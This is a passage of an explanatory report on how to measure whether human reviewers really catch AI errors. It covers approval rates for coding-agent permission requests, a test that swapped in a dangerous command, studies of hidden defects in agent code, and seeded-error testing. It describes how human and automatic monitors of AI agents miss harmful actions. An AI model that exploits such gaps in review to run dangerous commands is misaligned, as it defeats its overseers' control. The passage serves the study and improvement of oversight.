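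One reversed denial doesn't show how many others were wrong, and appeals in general are a poor substitute for checking a random sample. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. People may not appeal because their claim was weak, or because a few hundred dollars isn't worth the trouble. After the investigation, a member of Congress wrote to Cigna about figures for a different process, advance approval of procedures, where about 80% of denials are overturned. According to ProPublica, she argued that if Cigna's ordinary policies had similar reversal rates, PxDx would be making patients pay for care that their insurance should cover. Her argument is a good reason to examine PxDx denials, but the 80% figure doesn't measure how many of them were wrong.

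The data came from a monthly spreadsheet that showed Cigna's medical directors how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. The company tracked their speed but not how many wrong denials they caught. A doctor who stopped to open files would have looked less productive.

Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their complaint gives the same figures as ProPublica, and one of them had learned of PxDx from ProPublica's article, so the complaint is not independent evidence of the review times. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in the members'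 interest) went forward. Courts generally assume at this stage that a complaint's factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't settle how Cigna's doctors worked.

Three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial comes with a particular letter and that none of the three had one on file, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. People who suspect that nobody reviewed their case often have this difficulty, because they receive the decision but not the organisation's log.

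In August 2026 the parties were still gathering evidence, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they asked to question Cigna's last company representative in mid-October and to move the deadline for the plaintiffs' brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action to 29 October. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

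Average review time is most useful when it is absurdly short, as it was here. Otherwise, an auditor can learn more by checking whether review time varies with the case. Reading 40 pages usually takes longer than reading two, so a reviewer who spends a minute on each file probably isn't reading the longer one, even though her average looks reasonable.

### Permission requests from coding agents

Software developers have recently published some of the largest data sets on human approvals. Coding agents are AI systems that write code and run commands on the user's computer, and many ask for permission before running a command that could do damage. This puts the user in the loop in the strict sense.

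Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. An earlier company post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. The two figures may cover different users and different kinds of commands, so the increase doesn't show that people became more careless.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and points out that the same users reject 39% of Claude's plans. The comparison shows that users are willing to say no. But a user can reject a plan because she prefers another approach, while she rarely has a reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. An approval rate of 97% is therefore not, by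 itself, evidence that users are failing to catch dangerous commands.

OpenAI's experience with its coding agent, Codex, supports this. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI model that decides on permission requests in the user's place. The model approves around 99% of them, a higher rate than Claude Code's users, but it blocked 90.3% of the test cases in which an agent took a harmful step that the user hadn't asked for. So a check can approve nearly everything and still catch most of what it should, although the developers wrote the test cases themselves and real ones may be harder to recognise. The researchers give no approval rate for people, but say that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

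Anthropic had better evidence than the approval rate. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more other requests. An automatic check of the kind Anthropic wanted to introduce blocked 89% of the same commands.

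These are Anthropic's own figures, published to justify a change to its product. The testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their employer's database. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers blocked, so we don't know their false-alarm rate. But even if the real catch rate were several times higher, many dangerous commands would go unblocked.

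The test also shows why the rejection rate is so uninformative. Suppose users receive 100,000 permission requests, 100 of them dangerous. If they reject 3% of all requests but catch only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, about 14 of their 3,000 rejections stop something dangerous. If they caught all 100 and rejected the same number of harmless requests, they would make 3,086 rejections. The rejection rate would rise from 3% to about 3.1%, which nobody would notice in a log, while the number of dangerous commands that got through would fall from 86 to zero.

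An approval rate also leaves out actions that users were never asked to approve. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users have switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands of a certain type, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users had permitted every command starting with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes. Staff who approve 97% of requests may see only half of the commands that could do harm. An organisation should therefore count all the risky commands that ran, including those nobody was asked to approve.

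In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when Claude makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers' results suggest that these reviewers will need more than a button to approve the next command.

### Programmers who missed hidden defects

Anthropic recorded only whether the testers blocked the command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) collected more detailed data to learn which signs distinguish good review from bad. They observed 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python as they oversaw a coding agent. Software logged each click, keystroke and message to the agent, while glasses tracked the participants' gaze and a watch took measurements such as heart rate. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident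 they were that the program met all its requirements and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.

Each participant did six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that failed an automatic check because of an obvious fault, and one that passed the check despite a hidden defect. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They finished a task when the code had passed the check and they were satisfied.

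This produced 71 usable tasks with a hidden defect, and participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%). In four others, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. The averages below compare the 28 tasks with the 43 in which the defect remained.

| Measure | Defect resolved | Defect not resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first round | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence, second round | 4.22 | 3.94 |
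| Self-rated thoroughness | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Eye fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |

**Confidence** was nearly useless as a proxy. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 unresolved tasks. Between the rounds they saw how their first three programs had done, but their average confidence on tasks with a hidden defect fell only from 4.17 to 4.09. Rechecking only the cases that reviewers marked as unsure would have missed most of these defects.

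Thoroughness ratings were more informative, but only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. Sixteen participants resolved one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Participants also rated themselves higher than they usually did when they had spent more time or run the program more often. Between people, the ratings had no significant relationship with either measure. People may use the scale differently, so a manager can't use the ratings to tell which of two reviewers checks more carefully. A fall in one reviewer's ratings might be worth following up, but the ratings may become less informative once she knows her manager is watching them.

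The difference in time is large, but it doesn't show that slower review catches more errors. Participants who noticed the defect still had to correct it, by editing the code or instructing the agent, and then test the result, while those who noticed nothing could go on to the next task. Some of the extra five minutes was therefore spent after finding the defect, and the study doesn't separate that time from the time before. The same problem affects ordinary logs wherever overriding takes longer than approving. If a radiologist can accept a draft report with one click but has to rewrite it to disagree, her average time will rise with every override, whether or not the override is right. A log should record when she reaches her decision as well as when she finishes the case.

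The six programming tasks give another reason for caution. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a program that merged overlapping class times, and only 1 of 12 found its defect. They spent the least time on a billing program, an average of 6.1 minutes, and 9 of 12 found the defect. A minimum review time based on the billing task would have been easy to meet on the timetable task without finding the defect. Catch rates ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, so they also depend heavily on the choice of errors.

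Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that pauses in typing might indicate reading or thinking. Participants who resolved the defect spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement made no difference. A monitoring system that treats constant activity as a sign of diligence could therefore rate the worse reviewers higher. But pauses have the same weakness as total time, because they can include time spent waiting for the agent to repair a defect. Nobody has shown that pauses before a reviewer discovers the defect predict the discovery.

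The glasses and the watch added little information. Participants who resolved the defect moved their eyes less often on average, but the 16 who resolved one defect and missed another had more fixations in the task where they succeeded. The watch's measurements did not reliably distinguish tasks with a defect from tasks without one, or successful reviews from unsuccessful ones. They mostly reflected participants becoming calmer over the session.

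Programming skill made a detectable difference to whether participants resolved the hidden defects, but experience with AI agents did not. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the figures are uncertain, but it makes sense that skilled programmers would do better. Reviewing code requires knowing what could be wrong with it, which people don't necessarily learn by delegating the work to an agent. Employers choosing reviewers should therefore give more weight to knowledge of the task than to familiarity with the tool.

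An obvious failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 results came from just six people, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. If it holds up, a reviewer's performance could depend on what the AI did a few minutes earlier, and a monthly average would hide this.

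### Checking without finding anything

An organisation might well measure oversight by whether the reviewer checked the output at all. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic check in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect. A log of these actions would show review in 92% of those tasks, more than twice the share in which participants resolved the defect.

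All 28 successful reviews included extra checking, but so did at least 37 of the 43 unsuccessful ones, so the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.2. The absence of extra checking was more informative, since participants who relied on the automatic check alone never resolved the defect, but they did so in only six tasks.

Dissanayake and colleagues read the participants' messages and test code to find out where the checking went wrong:

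| Stage reached in the 71 tasks | Number |
|---|---|
| Any extra checking | 65 |
| Checking a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Producing evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognising the defect from it | 30 |
| Resolving the defect | 26 |

Participants resolved the other two defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop, from 65 to 26, is between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, people did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. The researchers assigned stages by judging what a message or test was for, and a second coder agreed with the first on 75% of a sample, so the boundaries between stages are approximate. The drop from 65 to 26 is too large to be explained by that imprecision.

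Generic checks can miss errors like the one in the billing program, which was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and a refund of the same amount would see a balance other than zero, but would notice the error only if she remembered that the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of this kind but didn't recognise what it meant.

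Between the two rounds, the share of hidden defects that participants resolved rose from 28% to 51%, while the share of tasks with extra checking stayed at about 92%. Practice with the tasks and the results participants saw after the first round may each explain part of the improvement. Whether a check could have exposed the defect was a better measure than how often participants checked, but the researchers could use it only because they had planted the defects themselves.

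## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

When researchers plant errors, they can count the ones that reviewers approved, which ordinary logs don't show. The reviewer's task resembles a classic psychology experiment in which people listen to noise and say whether it contains a faint tone. Some people hear the tone better than others, and some are more inclined to say yes. Signal detection theory measures these two things separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight, where the tone corresponds to an inaccurate or unfair output and saying yes corresponds to objecting to it.

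### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose each output of a head-scan tool leaves the radiologist with some level of suspicion. Wrong outputs tend to make her more suspicious than right ones, but the levels overlap, since a calcium deposit can look like blood and a thin bleed can be easy to miss. She objects whenever her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Her catch rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs she objects to, and her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs she objects to.

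The simplest version of the theory assumes that her suspicion follows one bell curve for right outputs and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the share of real cases that a test finds, which is closer to H.) It follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

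The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Reviewer B from the earlier example, who overrides outputs at random, has a d′ of 0. Reviewer C, who overrides 80% of wrong outputs and 1% of right ones, has a d′ of 0.84 + 2.33, or about 3.2. The formula gives no value for Reviewer A because she approves everything. She may be able to recognise errors, but we cannot tell from her record.

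The usual measure of the threshold is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. It is zero if the reviewer is as likely to miss an error as to reject a correct output, and positive if she is reluctant to object. For Reviewer C, it is 0.74.

The remedy for a low catch rate depends on whether reviewers can't recognize errors or set too high a threshold for overriding the AI. A radiologist who can't tell calcium from blood needs training or better images. One who can, but has to justify every override in writing, may have set her threshold too high. Telling her to be more suspicious would lower the threshold, so she would catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs.

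The way an AI system presents its advice can change how much evidence people need before they say something is present, without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation. The groups were about equally accurate, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. This shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation caused no significant shift, but it took people an average of 48.5 seconds per set, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

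A "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme, not catching an AI error, so the results don't measure oversight directly. They do show that an evaluator who compares only accuracy can miss a change in the kind of mistakes people make. If saying "present" meant accusing a suspect, a lower threshold for saying it would mean more false accusations, even if the total number of mistakes stayed the same.

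Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that people are poor at telling right AI advice from wrong. They analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten data sets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI's advice conflicted with people's own judgement, people stuck to their own in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but also in 66% of those where it was right. Berger and colleagues compared this with an arrangement in which a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's advice, settles each disagreement. Their averages imply roughly these values of d′:

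| Who settles a disagreement with the AI | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the advice | 80% | 66% | 0.43 |
| A second person, without seeing it | 47% | 29% | 0.48 |

The second person is hardly better at telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones, but sides with the AI far more often. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, siding with it more often raised overall accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, but also let more of its errors through. An organisation might prefer the less accurate arrangement, which lets fewer errors through, if its AI's errors do serious harm and its reviewers' needless objections do little.

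For the same reason, d′ can't replace the two rates. In an earlier example, a radiologist's review left one fewer correct report than the tool alone, yet the radiologist has a respectable d′ of 2.1. The formula also relies on the bell-curve assumption, which a single pair of rates can't test. An evaluator should report H and F, and use d′ to interpret them.

### Unfairness that no single case reveals

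A radiologist can in principle recognise a wrong reading from a single scan, but a recruiter may be unable to recognise an unfair rejection from a single CV. Suppose an AI system shortlists 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women. If a recruiter reviews 20 applications from each group, she would on average see six men and four women shortlisted. A system that shortlisted a quarter of each group would favour men by at least that much in about 29% of such batches, so the gap would be weak evidence of bias. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the expected gap would be 300 to 200, and a system that shortlisted both groups at the same rate would favour men by that much less than once in a million times.

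The recruiter's low catch rate would therefore not reflect her skill. Gaube and colleagues assign the monitoring of group fairness to people who see many decisions together over days or weeks. A test of this oversight has to plant a pattern. For example, testers could give the analyst a month of simulated decisions with a gap between groups and see whether she reports it.

Langer and colleagues point out that someone also has to define unfairness before anyone can score whether reviewers catch it. If 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants meet the criteria for a job, a system that shortlists exactly those people treats all qualified applicants alike, but it shortlists men at a higher rate. Whether an analyst who objects has caught an error or raised a false alarm depends on the standard of fairness, and testing can't determine which standard is right.

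### From noticing an error to stopping it

Noticing an error prevents harm only if the reviewer then corrects it properly and in time. Suppose radiologists notice 80% of a tool's wrong outputs, correct 75% of those they notice properly, and make 90% of these corrections before anyone acts on the output. Out of 100 wrong outputs, they notice 80, correct 60 and stop 54:

0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.54

Each percentage applies only to the errors that got through the previous step. A test that recorded only whether radiologists noticed the error would yield 80% and overstate the protection they provide by nearly half.

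The chain also shows where improvement would help most. If the radiologists noticed every error but nothing else changed, they would stop 67.5% of errors. If they noticed no more errors than before but corrected 95% of those they noticed, they would stop 68.4%. A radiologist who doubts a flag but doesn't know what the bright spot is needs a second opinion more than training to be vigilant.

Gaube and colleagues break noticing an error into three smaller steps: the reviewer must have the right information, detect the cue in it, and interpret the cue correctly. An evaluator who records where each error got through can tell which step failed. For instance, if radiologists object too late, the software should wait to alert the stroke team until the radiologists have looked at the scan.

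### A seeded-error test, step by step

A seeded-error test measures the chain without waiting for the AI to err. In a radiology department, it could go as follows.

1. Choose realistic errors. The evaluator collects wrong outputs that the tool has really produced, from incident reports and earlier audits, and sorts them by type (a missed bleed, a flag on a calcium deposit) and by severity.
2. Mix them with right outputs. Two experts check the ground truth for every test case. Otherwise a natural error might slip in among the "right" outputs, and a radiologist who caught it would get a false alarm for her trouble.
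3. Hide which is which. The seeded outputs appear in the same software as all the others, with the same layout and the kind of confidence score and overlay that the tool shows when it errs. Neither the radiologists nor their supervisors know which cases belong to the test.
4. Keep the workload normal. Radiologists read the test cases on an ordinary shift, with the usual queue and the usual phone calls.
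5. Keep the seeded errors away from patients. The safest test cases are old scans of patients whose treatment is over. The software holds back the reports on them, and someone on duty has the list of test cases in case a colleague starts to act on one. The evaluator also has to leave enough room in the queue that no real patient waits longer.
6. Score both rates. For each wrong output, the evaluator records whether the radiologist objected, what she wrote instead, and when. For each right output, she records whether the radiologist left it alone.

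The scoring should distinguish errors by severity. Suppose a department catches all 20 seeded false flags and four of 10 seeded missed bleeds. Its overall catch rate is 80%, but its catch rate for the errors most likely to kill someone is 40%.

The test can also show why a radiologist failed to catch an error if the evaluator asks for her own reading before showing her the tool's. If her first reading was wrong, she may lack the skill to catch the error. If it was right and she changed it after seeing the tool's, she had the skill but the tool's output misled her. Lee suggests counting these "changed-to-wrong" decisions. This version is better as a follow-up than as the main test because it departs from normal work, where the radiologist may see the tool's flag before she has formed an opinion.

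### How many errors a test needs

Thirty errors give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 24 of 30, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 63% to 91%. A hospital could not conclude from this result that its radiologists catch at least 70% of such errors, even though it observed 80%. It would need around 250 seeded errors to narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side. The estimate for the ten missed bleeds is much less precise, since four catches out of ten give an interval from 17% to 69%.

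The interval accounts only for random sampling variation. It assumes that the seeded errors resemble the tool's real ones and that every judgement is independent. If five radiologists judged six errors each, and one of them was exhausted, the true uncertainty is larger. The choice of errors can matter more than their number, as in the programming experiment described earlier. Testing reviewers on many copies of one of that experiment's hidden defects would have given a precise detection rate that was wrong for the other defects.

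Waiting for natural errors takes much longer than planting them. If the AI errs in 0.5% of cases, an evaluator has to establish the ground truth for about 6,000 cases, including those that reviewers approved, to find 30 errors.

Correct outputs are plentiful, so false-alarm rates are easier to estimate. Suppose the test also includes 270 correct outputs and the radiologists reject five of them. The false-alarm rate is then 1.9%, with an interval from about 0.8% to 4.3%, and d′ is about 2.9.

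### Airport screening

Airports have run seeded-error tests for more than two decades, under the name threat image projection. While a screener looks at X-rays of passengers' bags, the software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag. She then sees a message that the threat was artificial if she reported it, or that she missed one if she didn't. The weapon isn't actually in the bag, so missing it endangers nobody.

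In 2005, Hofer and Schwaninger examined whether airports could use these data to assess individual screeners. They recommended pooling enough results for statistical analysis and using a large library of images that represents the threats screeners must find. The difficulty of a test image depends on the angle of the weapon, what lies over it and how cluttered the bag is, so two screeners with the same catch rate may have faced tests of quite different difficulty.

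Airport screening shows that an organisation can plant errors in live work every day without stopping the work. But airport screeners search for weapons on their own, whereas a reviewer of AI outputs checks a conclusion that an AI system has already produced. A test of these reviewers therefore has to plant wrong conclusions that look as plausible as the system's real mistakes.

### Are the errors too easy, and do people know?

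Seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones, because an evaluator tends to invent errors she can recognise herself. Using the tool's past errors helps, but these include only errors that somebody noticed. To find some of the errors that everyone missed, she can have experts read a random sample of approved scans without seeing the tool's output. She can also compare the department's catch rate on seeded errors with its catch rate on the natural errors in that sample. A much higher rate on the seeded errors would mean that they were too easy.

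A test that uses easy errors is more informative when reviewers fail than when they succeed. Most of Anthropic's testers failed to block even a clearly dangerous command, and they would probably do no better on subtle dangers. Catching easy errors shows little more than that reviewers were paying attention.

Reviewers may also be more careful when they know they are being tested, so evaluators usually tell staff that tests happen throughout the year but not when. If the possibility of a test keeps staff alert all year, the higher catch rate is real, though it may last only as long as the testing does. The evaluator can look for signs that staff have recognised a test, such as longer reading times or more overrides on the days when she seeds errors.

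A worse problem is that staff may learn to recognise the fakes. If the same scans keep coming back, or seeded flags have a slightly different colour, radiologists will catch the fakes without getting better at catching real errors. They may even dismiss a real error as another test. So the test cases need replacing regularly, and staff have to treat every suspicious output as real until someone tells them otherwise.

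### Rare errors are easier to miss

Seeding also makes errors more common, and people find common targets more reliably than rare ones. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

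Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the patients had cancer, and missed 12%. The study did not involve AI, but a test that seeds many errors into reviewers' work would raise the frequency of errors in the same way.

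Signal detection theory suggests one reason. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best threshold depends on how often signals occur, on the person's sensitivity and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. In simplified form, a reviewer should object if what she sees is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

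β = (share of right outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a needless objection ÷ cost of a missed error).

When errors are rare, most of her mild suspicions are mistaken, so it makes sense to object only when she is nearly sure. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who considers both mistakes equally costly, the best threshold gives these rates:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
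|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

Her ability is the same in all three rows. A test with errors in half of the outputs would give her a catch rate of 84%, although she catches a third of the errors or fewer in her daily work. She makes as few mistakes as her ability allows, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference. But if a missed error does 19 times as much harm as a needless objection, the best threshold at an error rate of 5% is the one in the first row. A hospital that wants its radiologists to catch rare errors has to accept many more needless objections and stop penalising people for them.

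Planting errors gradually keeps the test closer to normal conditions. If a department reads 200 scans a day with a tool that errs on 0.5% of them, the tool makes about one error a day. Planting 30 errors among 300 scans would raise the error rate to about 10%, roughly twenty times the usual rate. Planting one a day would raise it to only 1% and still produce 30 test results in a month.

Where slow seeding isn't practical, the evaluator can correct for the difference by measuring d′ in the intensive test and the false-alarm rate in daily work. The false-alarm rate is relatively easy to measure by checking the few outputs that reviewers reject. If d′ is 2 in the test and the everyday false-alarm rate is 0.7%, the formula gives an everyday catch rate of about 32%. This estimate may be too high because it assumes that rarity affects only the threshold. A reviewer who hasn't seen an error for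 weeks may also look less closely, which lowers d′.

Most airport screeners will never see a real bomb in luggage, so threat image projection adds artificial images of threats to their X-ray scans to give them something to find. An organisation could likewise permanently seed errors into the work its reviewers check, both to measure how many they catch and to keep them attentive.

### Planted wrong advice in medicine

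Medical researchers have used planted errors to measure automation bias. The best-known of these experiments is the 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, mentioned earlier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes the design. The 27 radiologists had to assign each mammogram to a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram is. They believed that the suggestions they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

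| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column may understate how many errors the radiologists noticed, because a radiologist who rejected the wrong category but chose another wrong one also counted as incorrect. The high error rate (30% of the 40 suggestions) could have made them more suspicious than they would be of a product on the market, while the ten correct suggestions at the start could have made them less suspicious. A hospital therefore can't use the 45.5% for very experienced radiologists to estimate how its own staff would perform.

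Newer trials have tested advice from language models, which comes in fluent prose rather than as a number on a scale. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, randomly divided 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course into two groups. All of them worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. One group received suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for some cases, as specified in the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted the model and that the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

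The physicians had been trained and were free to ignore the model, which an organisation might cite as proof of oversight, but wrong advice still harmed their reasoning. The trial had no comparison group of physicians who hadn't taken the course, and who might have done worse, so it doesn't show that the course was useless.

A larger trial from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested two aids together that were meant to help physicians resist wrong advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One aid was a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmarks. The other was a traffic light for each case, which showed the average accuracy rating that three other language models gave the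 recommendation. Physicians who had both aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The aids probably helped, though the interval is consistent with a very small benefit. The traffic light is an automatic error detector, and physicians could have improved by following it instead of looking harder at the case. If so, they would be vulnerable whenever the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT. The score also measures the overall quality of a physician's reasoning, so it doesn't give separate rates for catching errors and raising false alarms. A hospital considering such a traffic light would need both rates, since too many red lights could lead physicians to reject good advice.

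In both language-model trials, the physicians judged written cases about fictitious patients. They couldn't examine anyone, order another test or ask a colleague. In the 2026 trial, half of the recommendations were wrong. Because of the rarity effect, physicians would probably catch a smaller share of errors from a model that was rarely wrong.

### Real errors in child welfare screening

The most encouraging evidence comes from errors that nobody planted. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff take reports of suspected child abuse and neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. A statistical tool gives them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from the county's records about the family. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw wrong scores for some calls.

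De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They were making real decisions about families in their normal work, so the result doesn't depend on how well a researcher imitated the tool's mistakes.

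The hotline staff may have resisted bad advice because they had information of their own. They heard the caller's allegations, which the tool didn't use, and could look up the family's history, so a score that was far too low for an alarming call would stand out. A radiologist who sees only the scan that the tool has already read has less to compare its output with. This explanation seems likelier than the idea that professionals resist bad advice in real life and follow it only in experiments, because the mammography readers were professionals too.

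The study shows that staff could distinguish wrong scores from right ones to some extent, but it doesn't show that they caught most of the wrong ones. A score counted as wrong if it differed from the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. A child with a correctly calculated low score may therefore still be in danger, and staff who rejected a wrong score may still have made the wrong decision about the family.

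## Comparing outcomes with and without review

Rejecting a wrong risk score protects a child only if staff make a better decision instead. To learn whether reviewers improve decisions, an evaluator has to compare what happens with review with what would happen without it. The difference is the oversight effect:

oversight effect = harm (or errors) without review − harm (or errors) with review.

The net benefit of review is the harm that would occur without it minus the harm that occurs with it. This difference is positive if reviewers prevent more harm than they add. The harm with review includes any caused by delay, as when an AI system's correct flag waits two hours for a radiologist to sign it.

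### Counting errors and weighting them

For yes-or-no outputs, this comes to

oversight effect = wrong outputs × catch rate − right outputs × false-alarm rate.

For the three reviewers in the earlier example, who each saw 50 wrong outputs among 1,000, this gives:

| Reviewer | Calculation | Errors prevented per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A (approves everything) | 50 × 0% − 950 × 0% | 0 |
| B (overrides at random) | 50 × 5% − 950 × 5% | −45 |
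| C (overrides selectively) | 50 × 80% − 950 × 1% | 30.5 |

Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 here, so a reviewer prevents more errors than she creates only if her catch rate is more than 19 times her false-alarm rate. Reviewer C's catch rate is 80 times her false-alarm rate. If a new version of the AI gets only 5 outputs in 1,000 wrong and C's two rates stay the same, she corrects 4 errors and creates about 10, so her oversight effect is about −6. An improvement in the AI can therefore make a good reviewer harmful, unless she also becomes more reluctant to object.

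Counting errors treats every error as equally bad. Suppose a head-scan tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 scans, of which 10 are missed bleeds and 40 are false flags. A missed bleed can kill the patient, while a false flag usually leads to an unnecessary second scan, so the hospital decides to count one missed bleed as 20 false flags. Two more invented reviewers, D and E, check the tool's readings.

| | Reviewer D | Reviewer E |
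|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds corrected, out of 10 | 2 | 8 |
| False flags corrected, out of 40 | 36 | 12 |
| New false flags added | 4 | 8 |
| Oversight effect, counting errors | 34 | 12 |
| Oversight effect, weighted by severity | 72 | 164 |

D prevents almost three times as many errors as E, but E prevents more than twice as much harm. E prevents more harm than D whenever a missed bleed is at least five times as bad as a false flag, so the hospital doesn't need an exact weight to rank them. It should still choose the weight before it sees the results, so that nobody can pick one that favours a particular reviewer.

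### Choosing the baseline

Studies of people working with AI use several baselines, and each answers a different question.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | Does the AI help people? |
| Reviewed AI against unreviewed AI | Does oversight help? |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | Is the combination better than using only one of them? |

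An employer can't prove that its recruiters oversee an AI tool well by showing that they make better decisions with it. Suppose recruiters make the right decision about 80% of applicants by themselves and 95% with the tool. If the tool alone is also right about 95% of applicants, the oversight effect is zero, because recruiters would reach the same accuracy by accepting everything it recommends.

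*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which the choice of baseline matters even more. Participants from the same pool used the same interface, with an equally accurate AI, to spot fake hotel reviews or classify pictures of birds.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Gain over people alone | Gain over AI alone |
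|---|---|---|---|---|---|
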